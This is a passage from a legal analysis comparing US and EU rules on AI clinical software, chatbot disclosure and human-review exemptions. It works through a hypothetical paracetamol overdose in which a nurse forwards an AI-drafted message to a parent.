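The opposite worry is that the new version relies too much on the clinician's review, a problem named in the title of another law firm's analysis, Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The guidance itself gives grounds for this worry. A clinician has to choose from a list of options but can accept a single answer with one click. In several examples, the FDA relies on the premise that a clinician should review, revise and finalise the output. But the statutory test is what the developer *intends* the software to enable. If a clinic gives its nurses twenty seconds per message, the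 software's legal status does not change, and no one has to tell the FDA. The developer also makes the initial decision about whether only one option is appropriate, and a model that is wrong about the treatment may be wrong about that too.

The worry does not justify a return to the FDA's 2022 guidance, because adding two inferior drugs to a list just to give the clinician a choice would not make anyone safer. It would be better to make the exemption depend on some evidence that clinicians using the product catch its errors. The FDA mentions usability testing, but says only that developers may need it "in some cases". A test of whether clinicians catch errors could use much the same method as experiments on automation bias.

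### European law and the purpose of the software

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021, when it replaced a directive from 1993. The directive aimed to protect "patients, users and, where appropriate, other persons", and the Regulation's first safety requirement covers the same three groups. The Regulation defines a "user" as any health professional or lay person who uses a device. Because it lists patients separately, a manufacturer must make a device safe for the patient even if only a nurse operates it.

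Software is a medical device in the EU if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, monitoring or treatment. The leading case is the Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017* (2017), usually called *Snitem* after the French trade association that brought it. Minssen, Mimler and Mak, in *When Does Stand-Alone Software Qualify as a Medical Device in the European Union?*, treat it as the Court's first decision on that question. A French decree had required national certification of all software that helps doctors prescribe. Snitem and Philips France argued that some of this software already had a CE mark as a medical device, by which the manufacturer declares that it meets EU rules, and that France could not require further certification.

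The Court agreed that software has a specifically medical purpose if it compares a patient's data with the drugs a doctor is considering, in order to detect contraindications, interactions and excessive doses. Such software is a medical device even though it never touches the patient's body and a doctor makes the final decision. Software that only stores or transmits data, or only displays the contraindications in a drug's instructions, is not a device. If a product has several modules, only the medical ones need a CE mark.

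The United States treats the same functions in the opposite way. The FDA's list of software that is not a device includes alerts intended to prevent medication errors, as well as alerts about drug interactions and allergies if the clinician can review the basis for them. The FDA treats the doctor's involvement as a reason to regulate less, but the Court of Justice gave it no such weight. *Snitem* also had a drawback for patients. Once a product has its CE mark, France cannot require a further certificate, and the French scheme had also required prescribing software to be free of advertising and to disclose who paid for it.

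### Rule 11 and its proposed revision

The Regulation divides devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. For class I software the manufacturer generally assesses its own product. From class IIa upwards, a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a member state designates to test products, must assess it. Rule 11 sets the class of software by the harm that could follow from a decision based on its output:

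- class III if the decision may cause death or an irreversible deterioration of a person's health;
- class IIb if it may cause a serious deterioration or a surgical intervention;
- class IIa for other information used in diagnostic or therapeutic decisions.

Software that monitors vital signs has its own rules, and all other software is class I. But the law firm Gleiss Lutz finds that virtually no medical software is class I at present, and Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 Proposal to Simplify the Medical and In Vitro Diagnostic Devices Regulations* (2025) finds that Rule 11 has moved even most self-management apps for patients into higher classes.

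Rule 11 refers to "a person's" health and does not distinguish between software for clinicians and software for patients. Elsewhere, the Regulation requires manufacturers to design devices for the skills lay users have and to reduce the risk that these users misread the results. The EU therefore adds protections for untrained users to a baseline that covers everyone, while the US regulates by default and lifts regulation when the user is trained.

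The European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026) lists uncertainty for companies and delays in patients' access to devices among the problems that led the European Commission to propose revising the European rules. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which it adopted on 16 December 2025, would rewrite Rule 11. According to RAPS's *MedCon*, a conference report from a society of regulatory professionals, software would start in class I under the new version and move up only if an exception applied. A Commission official told RAPS that the aim was to avoid high classes for software with limited impact on patients and to follow the risk categories of the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF).

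Lawyers and manufacturers disagree about how much would change. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* expects almost all medical software to stay in class IIa or above. COCIR's *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software*, a manufacturers' position paper, says the terms "inform", "drive" and "risk of causing" are too open to interpretation. The choice between "inform" and "drive" could matter a good deal to patients, because the IMDRF framework ranks software lower if it only informs a clinical decision than if it drives one. Developers of clinicians' tools would have good reason to say that theirs only inform, which could in effect create an exemption for professionals in European law. But the framework also treats a serious condition as critical when lay people use the software without professional support, and the final Rule 11 ought to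 keep that feature if it borrows the categories.

The AI Act's protections for high-risk systems would also stop applying to software that dropped to class I, because the Act's 2024 text counts AI in a medical device as high-risk only if a notified body must assess the device.

The revision is not yet law. The Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report from June, shows that member states were still working on it. The European Parliament's public health committee has since adopted its position, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* from early December. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* describes that position as largely the Commission's proposal with some changes. On 8 December 2026 EU health ministers agreed on a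 general approach, the Council's negotiating position, according to Sigmalive's *Συμβούλιο Υγείας ΕΕ* (2026). Parliament and Council must still agree on a common text, and the present Rule 11 applies until they do. Also on 8 December, TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* warned of safety gaps from fewer independent checks and weaker requirements for AI. The association represents German testing bodies, which earn money from such checks but also know their results.

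### The paracetamol message under both systems

In the United States, the nurse's drafting tool easily meets the first two criteria, because it uses a child's weight and ordinary medical information. Its user is a registered nurse, and a routine fever question is probably not time-critical. But the draft contains one specific dose, which looks like a treatment directive. The developer could ask for enforcement discretion, arguing that only one dose is appropriate. An opponent could reply that ibuprofen, or no medicine, is also an option for a child with a fever.

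The FDA's fourth criterion would probably decide whether the tool counts as a device. If the tool shows the nurse the calculation and links to the guideline, she can review the basis in seconds, and a draft that gave ten times the calculated dose would look wrong at once. In this case, meeting the criterion would also have protected the child. If the tool shows only a friendly paragraph with a number in it, she has nothing to review, and the tool should count as a device.

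In the EU, a tool that calculates a dose from a child's weight creates new medical information about a particular patient. Under the reasoning in *Snitem*, that is a medical device function, whoever reads the result. The tool would be in class IIa at least, and a notified body could well insist on a higher class because a repeated tenfold overdose can destroy a child's liver. The notified body, an independent assessor, would review the tool before any clinic used it and would presumably ask what happens when the model misplaces a decimal point.

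European and American law share a gap, because a developer may market the tool as a writing aid with no medical purpose. The Court of Justice repeated in *Snitem* that general-purpose software does not become a medical device just because a hospital uses it, and American law also starts from intended use. A disclaimer alone does not exempt the developer, because intended purpose under European law depends on the manufacturer's labelling, instructions and promotional material, and the FDA may also consider the product's design. A brochure that promises accurate answers to parents' medication questions would undermine the claim that the tool has no medical purpose. But a tool built on a general language model and marketed only as a way to draft replies might well fall outside both regimes, even though it can still write a dose of 1,800 mg.

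### When the clinician's text goes to the parent

Suppose the tool makes no mistake. It gives the nurse a note in clinical shorthand: "paracetamol 15 mg/kg q4–6h, max 60 mg/kg/day". The nurse, in a hurry, forwards it to the parent unchanged. Every figure is right, but the parent has to work out the dose, convert it into millilitres and know that "q4–6h" means every four to six hours. A parent who takes the 60 for a single dose will give a 12 kg child 720 mg, four times the correct amount and the whole day's maximum at once.

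American device law does very little for this parent. The exclusion depends on the audience the developer intended, so a tool made for clinicians doesn't become a tool for patients because one nurse forwards a note. The FDA's guidance even weighs against the parent, because its examples of functions that are not devices include software that helps a clinician assemble discharge papers, which patients take home. If the tool had sent the same words to the parent by itself, it would have been a device. The only difference is that a nurse pressed a button to send them, and she did nothing else in this case.

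The exclusion assumes that a professional turns the recommendation into advice for the patient. When the software writes the patient's message itself, the professional only has to approve it. A sensible reading of the third criterion would treat a draft addressed to a parent as advice to a caregiver unless the product makes the nurse confirm the important facts, such as the child's weight and the dose. The FDA could settle this with one more pair of examples. The January guidance hardly mentions AI, and Covington observes that it deals only with tools for professionals.

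European law handles forwarding better if the tool counts as a medical device. Manufacturers must assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and a busy nurse forwarding a note is easy to foresee. The manufacturer might have to make the tool write out the child's dose in millilitres whenever the text could reach a family, or block copying of the shorthand into the patient portal. But a program that only retrieved the dosing line from a reference work, without using the child's weight, would resemble the digital library that the Court left outside device law. The parent would receive the same shorthand, but device law would not require the manufacturer to consider who might read it.

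## Rules triggered by direct contact with an AI system

Chatbot laws apply because a person is dealing with an AI system, often regardless of the subject, whereas medical device law applies to software because of its purpose. Chatbot laws usually require the company behind the system to tell the person that they are dealing with AI. In the EU, this duty comes from Article 50(1) of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. In the United States, it comes from state laws, many of which cover only companion chatbots. A parent who asks a chatbot a question may therefore get a notice, but a parent who hears the same answer from a nurse usually will not.

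### The European notice

Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires the provider, not the deployer, to build any system that interacts directly with people so that they know they are dealing with AI by the start of the first interaction. National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement, and fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's Q&A page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

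The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July, explain when the duty applies. They are not binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but they are what companies and regulators have to work from. Four conditions must all hold:

1. The system is an AI system. An out-of-office email or a rule-based quick reply is not.
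2. The provider intends it to interact with people, which means that information or actions pass in both directions. One question and one answer are enough. A spam filter does not interact, and neither does a door that opens by facial recognition.
3. The interaction is direct. The AI itself communicates with the person, usually in real time or close to it, and this includes writing and sending messages.
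4. The other party is a human being, whether at home or at work. Exchanges between machines fall outside the duty if their output is not meant to reach a person.

The Commission usually considers one prominent notice enough, but it expects reminders in riskier settings, including health advice, legal assistance and AI companions. A line in the terms and conditions is not sufficient, nor is a general statement that a website's services use AI. The system must also disclose that it is an AI whenever somebody asks.

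### When a person passes the answer on

Under the third condition, the Commission excludes "mediated human interaction", in which someone is exposed to AI output without dealing with the system. This includes cases where customer service staff use AI tools to help them communicate, or where somebody else passes the output on. The question-and-answer page states that the AI must itself communicate with the person "rather than through a human intermediary".

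The guidelines classify chatbots in health care, education, finance and public services as direct interaction, along with voice assistants, robotic companion pets and agents that manage correspondence. Under the guidelines, the duty does not cover recommender systems, auto-completion, transcription, translation, or decision-support systems whose user sees the output but cannot respond to it. Excluding translation is surprising, because a patient who reads a machine translation of discharge advice sees AI output directly, and a missing "not" could do serious harm. But the patient does not converse with the translation tool, so Article 50(1) requires no notice.

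The Commission foresaw that companies might add a human to the chain just to avoid the disclosure duty. The "mere possibility" of human review does not remove that duty. If a service mixes AI answers with human ones, each AI answer needs a disclosure unless humans acting as the person's main contact have "properly reviewed and sent" it.

A nurse easily meets that standard if she recalculates the paracetamol dose and sends the message under her own name, but arguably not if she sends her fortieth draft of the morning without reading it. If she does not meet it, the parent should have had a notice, which the provider owes. But the provider finished designing the tool long before that morning and cannot know how long the clinic gives its nurses for each message. The guidelines also do not define proper review for this purpose.

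The Commission faced a similar problem with AI agents, whose providers often cannot predict whom an agent will contact. It decided that an agent should disclose that it is an AI wherever it is reasonably likely to interact with a person, and should say whom it acts for. Although the guidelines don't call for it, drafting tools could similarly put an AI label on every draft and let the nurse remove the label only by confirming the dose.

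Even where contact is direct, the provider can leave out the notice if it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person that they are dealing with an AI. The Commission reads this exception narrowly. The audience the provider should expect must have almost no doubt, and the exception does not apply if that audience includes children or others for whom the AI is less obvious. The Commission's examples of obvious AI include coding assistants open only to professional developers, and tools that only trained health professionals use to support diagnosis and suggest treatments.

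In the paracetamol case, Article 50(1) may not require a notice to anyone, because the nurse knows that she is using AI and the parent is corresponding with a nurse. The nurse loses little without a notice. Condition (a) of the four-part test requires her to know how the tool fails, and a notice that she is using AI would not have told her that it sometimes misplaces a decimal point.

Article 50(2) applies to the text itself, requiring providers of generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable form and make a means of detection available to the people who may see it. Systems already on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. An exemption for business uses does not cover text meant to leave the organisation, so a drafted message to a parent probably needs the mark. But the parent would have to suspect AI and run the message through a detector to find the mark,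 and the mark is lost if a nurse reads the draft out over the phone. The Commission only encourages professionals who pass on AI content without being deployers themselves to take steps to inform the people who finally receive it.

### California's companion chatbot law

*Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) reports that by June 2026, eleven American states had passed laws on AI systems designed to interact with consumers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, has influenced several of the others. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses in natural language and can meet a user's social needs, such as by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It excludes bots used only for customer service, business operations or productivity, most video game characters, and simple smart speakers.

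The definition depends on what a system can do, so it may cover more than products sold as companions. *The Rest of the West*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, warns that the definition could include coaching assistants and general-purpose chatbots.

The operator, meaning whoever makes the chatbot platform available in California, has these main duties:

- It must give a clear notice if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking that the chatbot is human.
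- It must not let the chatbot engage with users at all unless it maintains a protocol to stop it producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The operator must publish details of the protocol, and from July 2027 it must report each year how many referrals it made.
- If it knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the user is talking to AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and against telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

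As noted earlier, anyone injured by a violation can sue, not only users.

California has already replaced the duties towards known minors with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that it is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT, and that OpenAI supported the law. The full text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), limits children by default to one hour a session and two hours a day. Chatbots may not claim to be human or express romantic interest in a child. They may not try to diagnose or treat a child unless the FDA regulates them as medical devices. Lecher writes that operators will have to alert parents to a threat of self-harm, but the statute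 lets them connect the child directly to a crisis line instead.

Most of the new duties start on 1 July 2027. No separate date is set for deleting the old ones, and Californian statutes normally take effect on 1 January, so neither set appears to apply for the first six months of 2027. The self-harm protocol and the general notice continue throughout.

The new law also narrows who can sue over the duties towards children to "a child who suffers an actual harm" or a parent or guardian acting for that child, although public prosecutors can seek penalties. The wording does not require the injured child to be the user. If a chatbot encouraged a teenager to attack a classmate, the classmate could perhaps sue under Adam's Law, but an adult injured in the same attack could not.

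### Other states and a model bill

Oregon and Washington passed companion chatbot laws in March 2026, and both take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Idaho's *Conversational AI Safety Act* takes effect in July 2027. Idaho leaves enforcement to its attorney general and allows no private lawsuits, according to PolicyRisk's *Idaho S 1297* (2026).

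Consumer groups want broader rules. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay published *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), model legislation for states to adopt.

| Law | Which systems | Who must get a notice | Private lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Capable of meeting social needs | Anyone the chatbot could mislead, and known minors until SB 1119 takes effect | Anyone injured |
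| Oregon SB 1546 | Those that behave as companions, for example by remembering the user and raising emotional topics unprompted | Anyone who could reasonably take it for a human, and minors | Yes, with damages of $1,000 per violation |
| Washington HB 2225 | Capable of a human-like, lasting relationship | Every user, at the start and every three hours, and minors every hour | Yes, under the state's Consumer Protection Act |
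| Idaho | Open to the public and mainly simulating conversation | Anyone who could reasonably be misled into thinking it is human, and minors with accounts | None |
| People-First Chatbot Bill (proposal) | Any automated system that simulates conversation | Every user, before the first output, every hour, and on asking | Injured users |

For people whom an AI system affects through a professional, the exclusions matter more than the definitions. The Oregon Legislature's *SB 1546* excludes software that operates solely to support patient or resident care in a facility. Baker Botts' *Oregon SB 1546* reads the law's term "operator" as broad enough to include a health system that runs a chatbot for its patients. A hospital chatbot that checks on patients after they have gone home might therefore be covered if a court read "in a facility" literally. Idaho's wider exclusion exempts tools designed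 and marketed mainly for businesses, even where the intended users are the business's own clients, so a chatbot sold to clinics for their patients would probably be exempt.

The model bill has no exclusion for business tools. It bars chatbots from implying that their output is equivalent to a licensed professional's, and makes the provider liable for injuries to "a user" even if it took all reasonable care. It oddly defines "user" as any natural person, regardless of age. Read literally, that could include a child who swallows an overdose after a nurse copies a chatbot's answer. A court would more likely give the word its ordinary meaning, since the bill elsewhere refers to data that users provide to a chatbot. If the drafters wanted to protect people who never use the system, they could write "any person injured", much as California already does.

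### The same wrong dose by six routes

In each row of the table below, the parent of the 12 kg child is given the same figure of 1,800 mg.

| How the parent gets the dose | Notice under Article 50(1)? | Notice under California's SB 243? |
|---|---|---|
| Asks a general-purpose chatbot at home | Yes, unless the AI is obvious | Only if the chatbot counts as a companion and could pass for a human |
| Asks the clinic's own chatbot | Yes | Probably not, because it provides customer service |
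| Gets an email from the clinic's AI agent | Yes, and it should name the clinic | Probably not, because it serves business operations |
| Gets a draft that the nurse checked and sent | No | No |
| Gets a draft that the nurse sent unread | Arguably yes | No |
| Hears the nurse read the draft out by phone | No | No |

A nurse who checked the draft properly would normally have caught the error, so the case in the fourth row should be rare. The case in the last row is probably the most common way for AI advice to be passed on without a trace. Retyping the draft would also leave no trace.

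Contact is still a good trigger for the problem these laws address. A developer can tell from its own design whether a system talks to people, and a regulator can check for the notice by opening a chat, whereas finding out whether nurses read their drafts would take weeks inside a clinic. Contact also allows manipulation. A companion chatbot that flatters a lonely teenager or discourages a break does harm through the conversation itself. No professional is present who could satisfy any of the four conditions, so the duty has to be owed to the user. A duty to refer people in distress to a crisis line is workable only because the system receives the user's own words.

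Telling users that a chatbot is a machine is the weakest of these protections, because it does not make the chatbot's advice correct or its attention less persuasive. California's move from reminders to time limits and banned behaviour suggests that its legislators came to agree.

### Whether the professional's own duties fill the gap

The usual reply is that the parent in the last row does not need a chatbot law for protection, because the nurse must already take reasonable care that the dose is right, whoever drafted it, and can lose her licence if she does not. On this view, a notice about AI would add nothing.

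California's duty to make a referral arises when "the user" expresses suicidal thoughts. If a trained volunteer on a crisis line pastes a caller's words into a general-purpose chatbot, the user is the volunteer, not the caller. The caller loses very little, because the volunteer knows how to respond and belongs to the kind of service the chatbot would have recommended. If a personal trainer pasted in a similar message from a client, the law would treat it the same way, but the client would lose the referral without having someone qualified to help instead.

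However, Article 50(1) does not require the intermediary to be a professional. The American device exclusion requires a licensed or certified one, and the learned intermediary rule concerns prescribers. The Commission's own example of mediated contact is a customer service representative, who has no licence and owes loyalty to the employer. An insurer's agent might read out an AI tool's wrong answer that a policy covers a burst pipe. The customer hears a confident human voice and has no reason to ask for the answer in writing, though they may later have a claim against the insurer. Condition (d) is weak here, and (b) may be as well if the agent cannot interpret the policy without the tool.

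Condition (d) holds for the nurse, but (b) and (c) are in doubt. Her duty of care requires her to check the advice but does not give her time to do so. The duty concerns whether the advice is right and does not generally oblige her to say where it came from, although some American states now require licensed professionals to disclose their use of AI. The Commission's demand for proper review comes closest to condition (c), but it is weakened by falling on a company that cannot observe the review.

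At present, a clinic that buys an AI drafting tool and tells its nurses to send the drafts unread does not breach Article 50(1). Giving the deployer a duty as well would make more sense than putting a notice on everything AI helped to write, because the clinic sets the workload and can record whether a nurse opened the dose calculation before sending the message. The Commission warns of "banner blindness", and patients would soon ignore a label that appeared on every message.

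## Exemptions that depend on human review

Since January 2025, California has required clinics to label clinical messages to patients that were written by generative AI, unless a licensed or certified professional has read and reviewed them first. Some other laws also waive a notice if a professional has done a review, and some allow AI to be used in a decision only if a professional reviews it. The laws differ considerably in what counts as a review and what proof of it they require.

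### California's label and its exception

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024) applies to health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to communicate with patients about their health. Messages about appointments and bills fall outside it. Every other AI-generated message must include:

- a disclaimer that generative AI produced it, placed at the top of a letter or email, shown throughout a chat or video, and spoken at the start and end of a call;
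- clear instructions for reaching a health care provider, an employee or another appropriate person.

Neither requirement applies if a "human licensed or certified health care provider" has read and reviewed the message.

The legislative staff analysis *AB 3030 (Calderon)* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024) says that patients who know a machine wrote their instructions can apply "an appropriate degree of skepticism". Its example of the danger is an AI assistant that tells an elderly patient to swallow thirty tablets of Tylenol (paracetamol), though it notes that this had not yet happened.

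Suppose the clinic with the 12 kg child is in California. If its software sends the dose of 1,800 mg without a nurse, the parent sees a label at the top of the message and instructions for reaching a human. If a nurse reads and considers the draft, overlooks the extra zero and sends it, the parent sees neither. The exemption applies because she reviewed the message, even though she missed the error. The overdose is the same in both cases, but in the second the parent lacks the prompt for doubt that the committee wanted patients to have.

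If the nurse sends the draft unread, the exemption does not apply and the clinic has broken the law by leaving out the label. The parent cannot tell, because an unlabelled message could also be one that a nurse wrote or reviewed.

The committee's April 2024 draft would still have required a label on a reviewed written message, stating that AI had generated it and a human had reviewed it. Amendments in June replaced that label with the exemption, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2024). In August the state's hospital and medical associations thanked the bill's author for the latest amendment and declared themselves neutral. Writing for the associations in *AB 3030 (Calderon)*, Farouk and Soares (2024) accepted that patients want to know whether messages "really came from those providers or were generated by AI". Patients would have learned from the April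 label that a reviewed message was both, but the exemption does not require providers to tell them.

There is a decent case for the exemption, since it reduces the banner blindness that the Commission warned of and rewards a clinic for paying a nurse to review its messages. But if reviewers approve messages without checking them properly, patients may trust an unlabelled message more than they should. The seriousness of this risk depends on how often professionals miss AI errors, which experiments can measure.

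It is less clear why human review should also remove the requirement to include instructions for reaching a human. A parent who doubts a message can use a phone number no matter who wrote the message, and people probably wouldn't tire of seeing the number as they might of a warning.

The exemption also accepts almost any health care licence, because "provider" covers everyone licensed or certified under the part of California's code that governs the health professions. An optometrist could review a toddler's paracetamol dose, but an experienced, unlicensed receptionist could not. A licence helps with condition (d) of the four-part test, but it doesn't show that the reviewer has the skill condition (b) requires.

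### What counts as a review in Europe

The EU AI Act has a similar exemption for published text. Under Article 50(4), a deployer must label AI-generated text that it publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. The label is not required if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

In its guidelines of July 2026, the European Commission treats text as published if an indeterminate and fairly large number of unrelated people can read it. Private correspondence does not count, even when it is professional. The nurse's message to one parent therefore needs no label under Article 50(4), whether or not anyone has reviewed it. If the clinic put the same advice on its website, the article would apply, because public health is a matter of public interest. The website might mislead more people,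 but a parent is probably more likely to follow a message about their own child exactly.

The Commission defines human review as the deliberate examination of a text's substance by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. Checking the facts is the minimum. Editorial control means that a responsible editor can approve, change or reject the text on grounds of substance. The following are too superficial to qualify:

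- checking only spelling or grammar;
- having an editorial policy, without evidence that anyone applied it to the text;
- automated review, including review by another AI system;
- quick approval by someone who has not engaged with the substance.

The exemption also lapses if AI makes substantive changes after the human has signed off. If a clinic's doctor approves a web page on fever and the clinic then has a model shorten it, the clinic must either review the page again or label it.

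The Commission's definition is much better than California's "read and reviewed", which is undefined, and a Californian regulator could sensibly borrow it. Under it, a nurse who multiplies 12 by 15 has reviewed the dose, while one who only softens the greeting has not. Some errors would still get through without a label, because a nurse can do the multiplication and misread the draft, but the parent would have had someone actually check the dose.

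Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for publication. The Commission wants the name and contact details of whoever holds this responsibility to be public and easy to find, which helps to meet condition (d). In California, by contrast, human review removes the duty to tell the patient whom to contact.

### Texas and Utah: professionals who must tell the patient

Pierce's *New Law Requires Texas Physicians to Disclose AI, Provide Guardians EHR Access* reports that since 1 September 2025, Texas has required practitioners who use AI for diagnostic purposes to review the records it creates and to tell patients that they use it. The law, SB 1188, covers treatment recommendations based on a patient's medical record, so it probably applies to a tool that takes the child's weight from the record and proposes a dose. Each violation can cost between $5,000 and $250,000, depending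 partly on intent, according to the Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws*.

A second Texas law, HB 149, requires health care providers to inform patients or their guardians about AI, according to TMLT's *Texas physicians must disclose use of AI under new state rules*. Its scope is less clear. The Texas Medical Association describes it as covering care in which the patient "interacts with" an AI system, so a parent who hears only from a nurse would get no notice under HB 149. *New Texas Laws Require AI Disclosure in Healthcare*, a law firm's article, describes it as covering AI used in any health care service or treatment, including tools for diagnosis and treatment planning, so the parent would get notice.

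Even on the wider reading, the notice may do little for this parent. The clinic must provide it by the date of the first service and can do so through a web link. A parent might click past a general statement about AI at registration, then months later receive a message with the wrong dose and no mention of AI. California requires a label on the message itself but drops the requirement if a person has reviewed the message. HB 149 still requires notice after a review, but the clinic can give it separately from the message. Neither state therefore requires a reviewed message to tell the parent about AI when they are measuring out the syrup.

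Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, as narrowed in 2025, also puts the duty on the professional. People in licensed occupations must prominently disclose when a client is interacting with generative AI in a high-risk exchange, broadly one that involves sensitive information and personalised advice on matters such as health, law or money. But the duty still applies only when the client interacts with the system, so Utah's law probably leaves the same gap as Article 50(1) of the AI Act.

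### Rules that reserve the decision for a professional

Some laws regulate what AI may do in a professional's work, regardless of what the patient knows about its use. Illinois adopted one for psychotherapy in August 2025. Licensed therapists there may not let AI make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapeutic conversations with clients, and they may not use an AI-generated treatment plan without reviewing and approving it.

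Colorado's HB 26-1195, in force since 12 August 2026, is similar. According to Snell & Wilmer's *Colorado’s Three-Front AI Healthcare Landscape Has Shifted* (2026), AI may communicate therapeutically with a client only while the therapist takes part in the same live session. Being available or monitoring passively is not enough. Therapists must approve AI-generated treatment plans before using them, remain fully responsible for the output, and, at first contact, give clients written notice of the Act's restrictions on AI. Clients can easily notice a breach of the live-session rule, but they cannot see whether the therapist read the treatment plan.

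The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1139* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also regulates *utilization review*, in which an insurer decides whether care is medically necessary before agreeing to pay for it. Suppose the overdosed child spends three nights in hospital and the insurer's software classes the third as unnecessary. The insurer may not refuse payment on that output alone. A licensed clinician, or another regulated professional competent in the specific clinical issues, must review and approve the refusal, and somebody must also check the terms of the insurance plan. The software must consider the child's own clinical history and may not rely solely on group data.

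Approvals need no such check, and insurers may use AI to speed them up. This difference is sensible because a mistaken approval costs the insurer money, while a mistaken refusal may leave a patient without treatment.

HB26-1139 is strong on condition (c) because a human must approve each refusal. It also requires the reviewer to have relevant competence, which is stricter than California's rule accepting almost any health care licence, but it sets no minimum time for the review. It is weakest on condition (d), because the reviewing clinician works for the insurer or its contractor and is not treating the child. The legislature wanted clinicians who are "accountable for these decisions", but under the Act insurers disclose their use of AI to state agencies, not to patients. To challenge the result, the family has to rely on other law, such as the right to "meaningful human review" in Colorado's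 separate law on automated decisions.

California took a weaker approach in AB 1979, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026 and which should take effect in January 2027. The bill's wording changed considerably before it passed. An early version would have barred clinics from using AI to replace professional judgment. After strong opposition, the April version said that no clinical decision could rest solely on a system's output, and that a professional must exercise independent judgment when approving one. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) from May shows that "clinical decision" then included educating patients and their families, which would have covered the reply to the parent.

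The final text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026), requires a clinic to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that the provider "retains the ability" to exercise independent judgment. A nurse who could correct every draft but never does fits that wording. The wording may still help with condition (b), because a nurse with twenty seconds per message arguably has no ability to judge it. If a licensing board reads the Act that way, the Act will be the rule that comes closest to regulating the nurse's workload. The duty also falls on the clinic, which sets that workload.

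AB 1979 also bars clinics from using AI to instruct unlicensed staff in work that legally requires a licence. For example, a clinic could not have a receptionist pass on doses that the AI proposes.

On the same day, the governor vetoed AB 2575. According to the California Hospital Association's *AB 2575 (Ortega, D-Hayward)*, the bill would have let workers in direct patient care override a system's output and protected them from punishment by the hospital, even when a patient came to harm.

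### What AI developers require of their customers

Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell access to their models to other businesses, have put review conditions into their usage policies. Like Texas, Anthropic requires both review and disclosure. Under its policy that took effect in September 2025, customers who use its models for advice or decisions in high-risk areas, including health care, law, insurance and employment, must have a qualified professional review the output before it goes out. They must also tell people that AI helped produce it.

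But Anthropic stated at the time that these requirements apply to consumer-facing uses and not to dealings between businesses. A clinic's chatbot for parents is plainly consumer-facing. The nurse's drafting tool is harder to classify, because the developer sells it to a clinic and a nurse sees its output first, but the text is written for a parent. If the tool counts as business use, the policy requires neither the review nor the notice. The exclusion makes sense where the business customer employs qualified people, as a hospital does. It is much less convincing for software that ranks job applicants. The employer sees the ranking and the applicant does not, so a literal reading would leave the applicant without either safeguard.

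OpenAI's October 2025 policy makes no such distinction in its rule on professional advice. It forbids customers to provide tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical or legal advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. It also forbids them to automate high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review. The nurse's involvement would probably satisfy the first rule, but the policy does not define "appropriately", and a nurse who only presses send is involved in some sense. The rule also does not require anyone to tell the parent.

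Both policies are terms between the developer and its customer. A developer can close a customer's account for a breach, but it usually does not see what the nurse did with the model's output. The parent is not a party to the terms and normally could not enforce them.

### Proving that somebody looked

Laws that rely on review need some way to find out whether it happened. The four below differ widely.

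| Rule | What a human must do | Notice to the affected person after review | Record of the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 3030 | Read and review the message | None | None required |
| California AB 1979 | Keep the ability to use independent judgment | None | None required |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Examine the substance and check the facts | No AI label, but the publisher's contact details should be public | Deployer must be able to show compliance, with some choice of method |
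| Colorado HB26-1139 | Review and approve each refusal | None under this Act | Documentation and audit logs |

AB 3030 does not settle who must prove that a review took place. Courts usually expect whoever claims an exemption to show that it applies, so the burden would probably fall on the clinic. Its computer system may well record when the nurse opened and sent the draft. Sending it after two seconds would be good evidence that she did not review it, but a gap of two minutes would prove very little, because she might have been doing something else.

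Under Article 50(4), publishers can use professional standards to show that they reviewed a text. They can also sign a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission and member states have approved. The Commission warns that deployers who do not sign may get more requests for information, because regulators know less about how they comply.

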